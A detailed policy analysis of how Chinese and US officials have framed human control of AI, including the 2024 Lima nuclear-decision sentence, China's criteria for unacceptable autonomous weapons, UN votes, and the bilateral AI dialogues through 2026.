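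On May 19, the state broadcaster CCTV asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about reports of an agreement on AI. Guo replied that the two heads of state "had constructive exchanges on AI" and had agreed to start a government dialogue (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). As Malay Mail (2026) pointed out, this confirmed what US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already told the press informally.

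Bessent said that the countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models out of the hands of nonstate actors, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. Guo mentioned no particular danger and spoke instead of developing AI and governing it better for the common welfare.

It is unclear why the ministry waited. The drafters may have wanted attention on Taiwan and on the new phrase "constructive strategic stability," and seen little to gain from featuring AI. A less likely explanation is that officials had not settled the terms of the dialogue when the readout went out, since the trade teams had not settled their details either and Wang still described the trade results at length. The readouts did not mention that the two presidents had discussed AI in Beijing.

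### Two statements in Washington

On September 24 Xi raised AI twice, first in public at the arrival ceremony and then in the closed talks. In his speech at the ceremony, he asked the two countries to communicate more, cooperate sincerely and coexist in peace. He discussed AI as part of cooperation, just after asking that Chinese companies be treated fairly in the United States. He called the two countries "leading nations in artificial intelligence" before his line about capability, responsibility and human control, which he ended by asking that AI's development also serve "the well-being of the people."

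The Chinese text of the speech differs slightly in meaning from the English. In the English, the two countries should "develop and manage AI for good," which recalls the slogan "AI for good." The Chinese instead has 发展好、管控好, roughly "develop it well and manage it well," which is about competence more than morality. On control, the Chinese text uses a pair of balanced four-character expressions, 受控于人、造福于民, or "controlled by people, of benefit to the people," rather than the set phrase from Shanghai.

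The speeches also differ in what people are to control, which was AI in Shanghai and "the development of AI" (人工智能发展) in Washington. A government can control development, by deciding who may build what and how fast, without being able to stop a system that has already gone wrong. The difference may not be significant in a ceremonial speech, where the speechwriters may only have wanted a sentence that sounded good aloud. Still, someone who reads "always under human control" in English versions of both speeches could wrongly assume that Xi used the same words both times.

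*Always under human control* (Stan, 2026), an article on the technology site TNW, reports that the talks lasted about 90 minutes. In the English readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, AI has its own paragraph, between trade and Taiwan. Xi first says that the two countries may compete but "may cooperate even more," and that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other." He then says that they can continue their dialogue, discuss AI's risks and benefits, and work together against misuse and abuse. The sentence on human control comes next, and the paragraph ends by mentioning a people-centered approach and the progress of humanity.

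The Chinese readout is cooler about the rivalry than the English version. It treats competition as a fact (双方有竞争, "the two sides compete"), while the English has "may have competition." The next phrase differs more. The Chinese 各展所长 means that each side makes full use of its own strengths. The English, "draw on each other's strengths," suggests that each would also benefit from what the other has, which in AI could mean American chips or Chinese engineers. In the Chinese text, Xi also asks the two sides not to put up defenses against each other (相互设防), an apparent reference to US export controls, which he named at Woodside but doesn't name here.

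The Chinese text also has a play on words that the translation loses. The character 防, "guard," appears in the phrase about defenses and again in the sentence on misuse (共同防范). Together they suggest that the two countries should stop guarding against each other and guard together against people who would abuse AI. The Chinese for "misuse and abuse" is 滥用恶用, the same phrase translated as "abuses and malicious use" in the Shanghai speech. The September translation leaves out malice, so it sounds more like carelessness than the original does.

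The Chinese text is ambiguous about whether human control is a duty of the two sides, as in Xinhua's English report, or a general rule, as in the ministry's. The sentence has no subject and, like many official sentences, opens with 要 ("must" or "should"). The two sides are the subject of the previous sentence, so Xinhua's reading is natural, but the ministry's is equally grammatical. The arrival speech better supports the argument that Xi gave the two countries a joint duty, because they are plainly the subject there.

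The verb, 保持管控 ("maintain management and control"), is soft as well. Officials also use 管控 for keeping disagreements between governments within bounds. The wording leaves out the "always" (始终) of the set phrase. In Chinese, Xi used two wordings on September 24, and neither was the one from Shanghai.

### Why the two countries would have a special duty

Xi bases his case for a shared duty on the word 大国, which officials translate as "major country" or "great power." In both September texts he calls China and the United States 人工智能大国, "AI major countries." The translators wrote "leading nations" in one place and "strong AI capabilities" in the other. These translations obscure both the repetition and the link to a much older theme, the responsibilities of major countries, which Chinese leaders also discuss using the word 大国.

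Xi had raised those responsibilities at Woodside, Lima and Busan, each time apart from what he said about AI. At Woodside he argued that human society cannot solve its problems unless the major countries cooperate. In the arrival speech he made a milder claim, that cooperation between the two countries might not solve every problem but many would be hard to solve without it. The AI sentence applies this argument to one technology. In May, four months before Xi spoke beside Trump, the spokesperson Guo had made nearly the same argument, saying that "as two leading AI powers" the countries needed to work together.

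Xi did not explain why capability should bring responsibility, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If the most powerful AI systems come from American and Chinese companies, a system that escapes control will probably be one of theirs. The US and Chinese governments can inspect those companies, regulate them and order them to stop. Other countries would suffer from a failure they had little power to prevent, and a treaty among them would achieve little without the United States and China. On this reasoning, the two countries have more responsibility than others because they create more of the danger and can do more about it.

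The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on Xi's doubtful claim that the two countries have the capability to manage AI well. Being able to build a powerful system is different from being able to control it, and a Chinese state research institute described defenses for AI safety in 2026 as still exploratory. If the institute is right, the duty at present is largely to find out how to control such systems, and neither government can fulfill it just by deciding to.

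In this sentence, Xi gives both countries the same duty but doesn't say how they should divide it, or whether one must act if the other fails to. Each country could agree with the sentence and still wait for the other to act.

The argument also serves China's interest in status. In Lima, Xi had told Biden that the two countries must treat each other as equals. Describing both as major AI countries with a common responsibility treats them as equals in a highly contested technology. American officials who think the United States is well ahead could accept the responsibility but object to being ranked as China's equal. Xi may both believe the argument and welcome the status.

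Chinese officials don't conclude that the two powers may decide for everyone. When CCTV asked about a US-China race in AI, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if major countries have extra duties toward the rest of the world but no extra rights over AI.

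After the September visit, Wang Yi said that the two heads of state had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue mechanisms and jointly prevent misuse and abuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). In the readout, these points are Xi's suggestions about what the two sides "can" do, but Wang described them as things Trump had accepted. Wang accompanied Xi to the talks, so his account is good evidence that Beijing regards cooperation against misuse as agreed, but weaker evidence that Trump does.

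### Shenzhen, eight weeks later

Xi and Trump met again on November 19, when Trump came to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi's remarks on AI now took up one sentence. He said that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The table compares the Chinese readouts from September and Shenzhen.

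| | Washington talks, September 24 | Shenzhen, November 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | The two compete but can cooperate even more; they should not put up defenses against each other | Nothing specific to AI |
| Contact | They "can continue" (可以继续) a dialogue on AI | They "should strengthen" (应当加强) communication and coordination |
| Danger | Misuse and abuse (滥用恶用) | AI safety risks (安全风险) |
| Human control | "Maintain" human control (保持…管控); no subject | "Ensure" AI is "always" under human control (确保…始终); China and the United States are the subject |
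| Place in the readout | A paragraph of its own | The last sentence of a long paragraph on many issues |

Each change of wording makes the November sentence stronger. It says "should", which calls for action, rather than "can", which only permits it. Coordination implies that each government adjusts what it does in light of the other, which dialogue doesn't require. The named danger is also wider, since "safety risks" can include loss of control as well as misuse. The Chinese is broader still than Xinhua's English, because 安全 can mean either safety or security.

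The clearest change is in the last clause, which repeats the Shanghai phrase character for character. None of the five earlier readouts contains it. In July Xi had addressed the phrase to all countries, and in Shenzhen he applied it to China and the United States by name. The Chinese government treats fixed wording as a sign of settled policy, so this repetition matters more than the choice between "can" and "should." It suggests that officials now regard the phrase as the standard way to raise the subject with Washington.

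There are also good reasons not to read too much into the sentence. In the same paragraph Xi asks for stronger communication on trade, so the verb is ordinary summit language. Throughout the paragraph he urges officials to act on what the presidents have already agreed, which would explain a firmer tone on every topic. The text is also shorter, so its drafters had to compress. For instance, the AI passage no longer includes the word "dialogue", but that doesn't mean China had lost interest in the talks announced in September. AI had its own paragraph in Washington but came last in Shenzhen, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud.

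The verbs in English translations are a poor guide to the Chinese wording. When Guo spoke in May, the ministry's translators wrote that the two countries "need to" work together on AI, while Malay Mail's report used "should." The November change is real, because it appears in the Chinese, but it is a single instance. It would mean more if Wang Yi used the same words about the United States, or if they appeared in the action plan for the relationship that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up.

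### Trump in the Chinese texts and in his own words

Trump sounds close to Xi in the Chinese account of the September talks. According to that account, he said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on it. The White House had not published a readout by the next morning, Stan reported, so the Chinese text was at first the only official record of what Trump had told Xi about AI.

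His public statements that week were quite different. Hours before the meeting he wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that "Super Intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is." He added, "That is China's position also." The only guardrail he named was the US Department of Justice, which suggests he would rely on prosecutors and existing law. Two days earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it. Earlier in the month he had called fears about AI a hoax.

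If he wanted to leave the international rules alone, he described China's position incorrectly, because Xi had called in Shanghai for countries to agree on rules and standards through the United Nations. He had a point if he meant the pace of development, since Xi does not ask for a pause, a cap on the power of AI systems or a ban on any type of model in any of the leaders' readouts. The Business Times fairly saw "some openness to setting boundaries" in the arrival speech, but Xi did not propose a particular boundary.

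According to the Chinese readout from Shenzhen in November, Trump wanted more cooperation in farm products, energy and 超级智能 ("super intelligence"). This list places AI among things that countries buy and sell. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation. The Chinese readout omits this, so a Chinese reader would learn that Trump wants to work with China on AI, but not that he opposes the kind of global rules Xi had called for in July.

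The White House said that Xi had agreed to the name "super intelligence," but only Trump uses it in the November readout. Xi still says 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI. The drafters seem to have kept Trump's term as a courtesy without adopting it for Xi. Xinhua's English report omits Trump's line, so its readers would not learn that he had spoken about AI in the meeting.

The Chinese drafters were also careful about what they said Trump had agreed to. In the Lima readout, "the two Presidents" stress human control over nuclear decisions. In the 2026 readouts, human control of AI in general appears only in Xi's part. Beijing has said that Trump wants dialogue and cooperation on AI, but not that he accepted Xi's principle.

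## What does China say about human control of nuclear weapons and military AI?

On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This appears to be the only rule on human control that both governments have published as an agreement between their presidents. China has made its other statements on military AI on its own, in papers to the United Nations and in answers to reporters. After the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Xi had accepted a wider rule covering all major military decisions, but the Chinese readout does not mention one.

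### The Lima sentence

The two governments' accounts of what the leaders said are nearly identical. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed" the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." In the main readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they "stressed" it. Neither sentence mentions AI, although both are in paragraphs about it. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) does mention it, specifying human control "instead of AI."

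The US readout adds that both leaders wanted military AI developed "in a prudent and responsible manner." China's main readout doesn't include this, though a Chinese spokesperson gave a version of it a few hours later. The phrase closely follows China's 2021 position paper on military AI, so Chinese diplomats may have supplied it. But the Biden administration also used the word "responsible," which appears in the title of a 2023 US-led declaration on military AI that China never joined.

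Washington had wanted something like the nuclear sentence a year earlier. Just before the Woodside summit, the South China Morning Post reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) described the hopes this report raised, but no ban followed. According to a New York Times report cited in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the two sides left AI in nuclear command to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi instead of setting up formal talks. *Too Much Too Soon* calls this unsurprising because the governments had hardly ever discussed military AI directly.

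The wording then took more than a year to negotiate, according to *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). Sullivan attributes this to Chinese officials' distrust of American proposals for reducing risk and to Russia's opposition to similar language in international bodies, which meant that agreeing with Washington would have set Beijing somewhat apart from Moscow. Sullivan helped negotiate the wording and has an interest in making the result look hard-won, but the failure at Woodside supports his account. China also agreed to the sentence only four months after breaking off nuclear risk talks over US arms sales to Taiwan.

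In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan was modest about the agreement, telling reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in the field. When a reporter asked whether China's position had changed, Sullivan left the reporter "to fill in the gaps," saying that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one.

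### What it covers and what it leaves out

A decision to launch nuclear weapons comes at the end of a long chain of work by people and machines. Specialists call the whole system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a paper by Mennesson and Harjani published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists its main functions as awareness of the situation, planning, decision-making, management of the forces, and execution of orders. The Lima sentence applies only to decision-making.

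Suppose a country's satellites detect the heat of several rockets. An AI system classifies them as missiles aimed at the capital and reports a high probability that it is right. A second system calculates which of the country's forces would survive and recommends two responses. The leader has perhaps ten minutes to decide, sees no reason to doubt the AI systems, and orders a launch. Even if the rockets were only carrying satellites into orbit, the government has kept to the Lima sentence, because a human made the decision.

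Mennesson and Harjani describe several ways this could happen. There is little real data on nuclear crises to train a model on, so a model that does well in simulations may fail in an actual emergency. An adversary could tamper with the training data so that the system ignores certain threats. Officers under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

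The sentence also leaves out conventional forces, which could start the crisis. Sullivan warns that AI-powered systems could set off or escalate a conflict by accident. The sentence also does not define human control or provide a way to verify it, and Sullivan concedes that counting algorithms is much harder than counting warheads.

Two months before Lima, China declined to endorse a broader text, the "Blueprint for Action" that governments drew up at a summit on military AI in Seoul. It called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" would cover early warning and advice to the leader. The text China accepted in Lima was limited to the decision itself.

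The difference matters because China is improving the parts that the sentence leaves out. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published in November 2025, China's State Council Information Office writes that the country is strengthening "strategic early warning, command and control" and rapid response. The same passage describes nuclear command as highly centralized, with units strictly following the orders of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Party commands the armed forces. That is a form of human control over launch, though the passage does not mention AI.

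China also pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, which affects how dangerous a false alarm would be. A government that retaliates only after warheads land can wait to see whether a warning was real. If it uses faster warning to launch before they land, it has to rely on its sensors and any software that interprets their data. The white paper commits China to "striking only after being attacked" but doesn't define when an attack begins.

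### Has either government repeated it?

China and the United States do not seem to have jointly reaffirmed the Lima sentence. When a reporter in Lima asked whether the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said he had "no assurances of any kind." The Chinese readouts of the four Trump-Xi meetings since then don't repeat the sentence. Xi's 2026 remarks on keeping AI under human control are broader and would logically include nuclear weapons, but he did not mention them.

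China abstained on December 1, 2025, when the UN General Assembly voted on its first resolution about AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to the United Nations record, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" continue over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it.

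These votes may be consistent with what China said in Lima, because the resolution covers the whole apparatus around the decision to use nuclear weapons, not only the decision itself. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish national policies that affirm human control. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI for these systems. Mennesson and Harjani describe China's reasoning as similar. China probably also objected to the call to publish policies, since it says in the white paper that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suited to each country's conditions.

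The American vote also reflected a wider hostility to international rules on AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation opposed a companion resolution as a step toward "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. By the end of 2025, both governments had declined to extend the Lima principle to the systems that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons, though the United States refused more firmly.

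### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

On November 20, 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that, under the agreement, people should "always be involved" when SI ("super intelligence," here meaning AI) makes a military decision of any kind, and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions." Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

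The first rule covers any military decision, while the others cover only major actions. A ship's defensive gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the others. Bessent did not say what counts as major. He also spoke of humans being "involved," which is a weaker requirement than control. An officer who approves a target from a computer's list every few seconds is involved, but may have little control over the decisions.

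The Chinese readout, which Xinhua published on the afternoon of the meeting, includes Xi's general statement about keeping AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions, either in Xi's remarks or among the points both sides agreed on. In Lima, by contrast, Sullivan told reporters that the agreement would appear in the readout, and both governments published it within hours.

A week later, a reporter at the Chinese defense ministry's monthly press conference referred to the Shenzhen meeting and asked whether China would welcome a visit by the US defense secretary (*2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录*, 2026). The spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, replied that the two militaries keep up regular dialogue and that China is ready to help carry out the two presidents' "important consensus" (重要共识). He did not say what the consensus contained or mention AI, so his reply did not confirm Bessent's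 account. Chen also discussed talks that American and Chinese officers had held in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, which covered safe encounters at sea and in the air.

Beijing appears to have neither confirmed nor denied the agreement since. Its silence is weak evidence that Bessent made it up. In May, the Chinese readouts left out AI, and the Foreign Ministry did not confirm until days later that the presidents had discussed it. Chinese drafters may have preferred to keep a military understanding private, particularly before their armed forces had worked out what it would require.

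American officials have also reported more agreement than China acknowledged before. After the Beijing summit in May, Trump said that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and received "a very positive response." Wang Yi's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control, according to *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026). Chinese statements also did not affirm two agreements in the White House fact sheet, on Iran and North Korea.

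Bessent may have read a military meaning into Xi's general sentence. In a New York speech earlier that month, he had already called for "keeping human judgement firmly in command of the technology," according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Most likely, the presidents did discuss human control of military AI and neither objected to the principle. But until China publishes a matching sentence, the Shenzhen understanding doesn't have the standing of the Lima one.

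The two countries are unlikely to have agreed to give up a significant military advantage. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, argued before the May summit in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that nuclear launch is "likely a class of one," the only military capability where the two governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Bessent's rule on major operations may be consistent with that view. Governments already expect to decide for themselves whether to start a war, and a human could give the order while AI systems plan the attack and choose most of the targets.

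### When China calls a weapon unacceptable

China's own position is most precise on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these for more than a decade in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In April 2018, China gave the talks a position paper that listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

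- It is lethal, with a large enough charge or other means to kill.
- It is autonomous, meaning that no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills or injures regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- It evolves, learning from its surroundings and expanding its abilities beyond what people expected.

The same month, Chinese diplomats in Geneva said they favored a ban on the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

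In a second paper, in 2022, China proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have the five characteristics on the list, and to allow "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Many other governments also want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but governments disagree about which ones to prohibit.

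The papers present the five as features of a single kind of weapon, which suggests that China considers a weapon unacceptable only if it has all of them. Lethality alone can't be enough, since that would make every rifle unacceptable.

A loitering drone carries an explosive charge and circles over an area until it finds something to attack. An operator might send one to a stretch of front line to hunt for air-defense radars. The drone recognizes a radar by its signals and dives without the operator's approval. The operator can watch its progress over a radio link and call it back at any time before the dive, unless the enemy jams the link.

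| China's test | Link working | Link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the entire task | No; the operator can step in | Arguable; nobody can step in now, but a person chose the area and the type of target |
| Impossible to stop | No; the operator can recall it | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target | No; it looks for radars | No |
| Evolves beyond expectations | No; its software is fixed | No |

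While its link works, the drone has only one of the five characteristics, so it is not unacceptable. It probably counts as acceptable if it can tell a military radar from a civilian one, such as an airport's. It is still an autonomous weapon under the definition most campaigners would use, because it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

The jammed drone is harder to classify. It has at most three of the characteristics, so China's ban would not cover it, but it also fails the test for acceptable weapons because nobody can suspend it. Weapons could easily fall into this gap between the two categories in a real war, where both sides routinely jam each other's radios. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by programming the drone to fly home when it loses contact, but commanders might not want that, since the enemy could then defeat it with a jammer.

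### Human control in China's broader military texts

China's December 2021 position paper on regulating military uses of AI covers much more than weapons that choose their own targets. China asks countries to keep weapon systems under human control, make sure people can halt them at any time, leave final responsibility with humans, and train operators. It also asks governments, "especially major countries," not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Xi later expressed the same idea, that major countries have special duties, in remarks to Trump about AI in general.

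The 2021 paper would cover the loitering drone, which the list of five does not cover. If people must be able to halt a weapon at any time, a drone that its operator cannot stop when someone jams the link fails that requirement, whatever its other features. But the paper is an appeal to all governments, and China did not attach it to a proposed treaty. A country that built such a drone would be going against China's advice, but it would not be breaking a ban that China supports.

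At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador Zhang Jun also said that people should be able to stop an AI system at critical moments, and he opposed using AI to pursue military hegemony. Three months later, in the Global AI Governance Initiative, China again asked major countries to be prudent and responsible about military AI.

China's 2025 arms control white paper was the country's first to include a chapter on emerging fields such as outer space, cyberspace and AI, according to Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. Jiang sees growing concern in Beijing about "cross-domain entanglement," in which new technologies blur the boundaries between kinds of warfare. For instance, an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite could blind a nuclear warning system even if the attacker only wanted to disrupt conventional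 forces.

In the white paper, China warns that fast-moving military uses of AI are changing the balance between offense and defense and threatening strategic stability. It blames much of the wider instability on "a certain country" that seeks "absolute strategic superiority," plainly the United States. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry 2025) interprets the document as a claim to a role in shaping the rules of arms control and a more forceful challenge to US conduct. Human control is part of that challenge. China can present the principle as a matter of common safety and also use it to criticize the military it regards as its main rival.

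The Defense Ministry did so on September 24, 2026, hours before Xi spoke at the White House. Asked about American media reports of the US military's extensive use of AI in operations, the spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, said that humans must lead in military uses of AI, that weapon systems must always be under human control (确保武器系统始终处于人类控制下), and that they must operate within international rules, according to Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026). The clause about human control is nearly identical to the set phrase from Xi's Shanghai speech, with "weapon systems" in place of "artificial intelligence."

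Jiang's answer is the closest known Chinese counterpart to what Bessent described in November, although it concerns weapons rather than decisions, and Jiang addressed it to everyone rather than offering it as an agreement with Washington. The answer makes Beijing unlikely to deny Bessent's account, because it would have to reject a principle much like its own. It is weak evidence of what Chinese forces do, because the Defense Ministry handles relations with the public and with foreign militaries, while the Central Military Commission commands the troops. China is not known to have published a counterpart to the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

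### Summits and votes

Since 2023, governments have held a series of summits outside the UN on responsible AI in the military domain, but none has produced a binding text. China and the United States both endorsed the general "call to action" issued at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more specific blueprint. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

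China abstained on UN General Assembly resolutions about autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. The 2023 resolution drew 4 votes against and 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024). The 2024 resolution drew 3 votes against, from Belarus, North Korea and Russia, and 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024).

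| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | In favor |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Abstained | In favor |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Abstained | Against |
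| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China's preference for certain forums could explain part of this. In the white paper, China rejects "attempts to replace the UN platform" in arms control, and the summits take place outside the UN. It has also long favored the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which work by consensus, so a single government can block a result. General Assembly resolutions need only a majority. But a preference for the UN doesn't explain why China endorsed the text from The Hague, or why it abstained in New York.

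The content of the texts better explains China's positions, since it supported the most general document in the table and held back as the commitments became more specific. By abstaining, China avoided openly opposing human control or joining Russia in voting against a principle that Chinese officials repeat in public. The United States changed its position more over the same period. It supported the first four texts under Biden and neither of the last two under Trump, so China's caution stands out less now than it did in 2024.

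### A narrow ban and a growing arsenal

Critics object that China's definition would prohibit almost nothing. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, argued in 2018 that China's position was strategically ambiguous, in part because the definition was so narrow. A weapon with all five characteristics would attack regardless of the target, including its own side's troops, in ways its designers had not foreseen, and nobody could call it off. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a government gives up little by promising not to use it.

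China's definition would allow some weapons that already exist, such as the Harpy, a drone China bought from Israel in the 1990s. Much like the drone in the example, the Harpy searches for radar signals and attacks the source without further orders. It would be allowed because it attacks only radars and does not learn, even though no human has to approve the target.

Meanwhile, China's forces are adopting more uncrewed weapons. Human Rights Watch lists China among the countries investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons for air, land and sea. On November 6, 2026, the Defense Ministry confirmed that a stealth attack drone, the GJ-21, had landed on and taken off from the Sichuan, an amphibious assault ship, according to Xinhua's *国防部新闻发言人就近期涉军问题答记者问* (2026). Three weeks later, Chen announced that the air force would devote a section of its display at the Zhuhai air show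 to uncrewed combat. These announcements show that China is building hardware that could run more autonomous software, but not how autonomous the aircraft are now, since a drone may still depend on a pilot on the ground.

China replies by describing its intentions. Chen was asked about media reports that the drone would change the naval balance in the western Pacific. He said that China modernizes its weapons purely to protect its sovereignty, security and development interests, and that its defense policy is defensive. On November 26, when asked about the shrinking military gap with the United States, he said that China never engages in an arms race with any country. The white paper contains both claims.

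The criticism still applies to weapons built for defense. A country can be unable to recall an autonomous weapon it built to defend itself, and the definition would treat that weapon the same way if an aggressor had built it. A better argument for the narrow list is that a broad one would cover useful weapons that few people object to, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. The 2022 paper allows for such weapons by accepting highly autonomous ones that people can suspend at any time.

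China could keep that allowance and still give its ban some force, but it would have to drop the last two characteristics and treat as unacceptable any lethal weapon that chooses its own targets and that nobody can stop. The gun on the ship would remain legal as long as a sailor could switch it off. The ban would cover the jammed drone, so China's forces would have to find out which of their own weapons keep attacking after the link fails.

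## What have the official US-China AI talks produced?

By early December 2026 the two governments had held two known rounds of official talks on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York and Washington in September 2026. In September they agreed to keep meeting and to open a line of communication about AI incidents. They have not published any rules for using that line, and there is no public record of the next round, which both had promised for November.

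### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met for one day in Geneva six months later, on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who managed relations with the United States as head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. His delegation included officials from agencies responsible for science, economic planning, industry and the internet.

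The delegations came to exchange views, not to negotiate. American officials told reporters beforehand that they expected no joint statement and would not bargain over US technology policy.

Each government then published its own account, which left out the other's complaint. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive, and said that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called it in-depth, professional and constructive, and said that China had objected sternly to US restrictions on its AI sector. It also said that China supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

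The two governments held no second round while Biden was president, although he and Xi praised the dialogue in Lima that November. Neither government gave a public reason, but the accounts of Geneva suggest that neither had much to gain from hearing the other's position again, because the Americans wanted to discuss dangerous uses of AI and the Chinese wanted to discuss access to technology. China's Foreign Ministry also lacked the authority to commit the agencies that regulate Chinese AI companies. Biden left office two months after Lima, and the Trump administration did not continue the Geneva format.

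### A "first" dialogue, two years later

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, but they signed nothing. Stan (2026) pointed this out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, just before the next attempt.

That attempt began on Sunday, September 20, at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States, and Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang represented China (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). None of the four works mainly on AI. They had met to discuss tariffs, and AI was one item among many.

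Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described this as a channel for communication that would carry far less weight than a treaty. According to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, the Americans had also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Greer said that export controls on chips were not part of the talks.

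Bessent called the meeting "very successful," according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Li called it "not bad." Xinhua's report, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and nothing about Bessent's proposal.

On September 24, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong announced that He Lifeng and Bessent, the lead officials for each side, had held a "first dialogue" (首次对话) on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism," according to China National Radio's *商务部：中美第八轮经贸磋商达成多项共识* (2026). It was the first in that forum and under those two leaders, but officials from both countries had already spent a day discussing AI in Geneva. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) kept the qualification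 about the forum. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, omitted it and reported that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI.

Calling the dialogue the "first" may also have suited both governments politically. It gives the Biden administration no credit, and it lets the Chinese Commerce Ministry start fresh on a subject that the Foreign Ministry had handled in Geneva.

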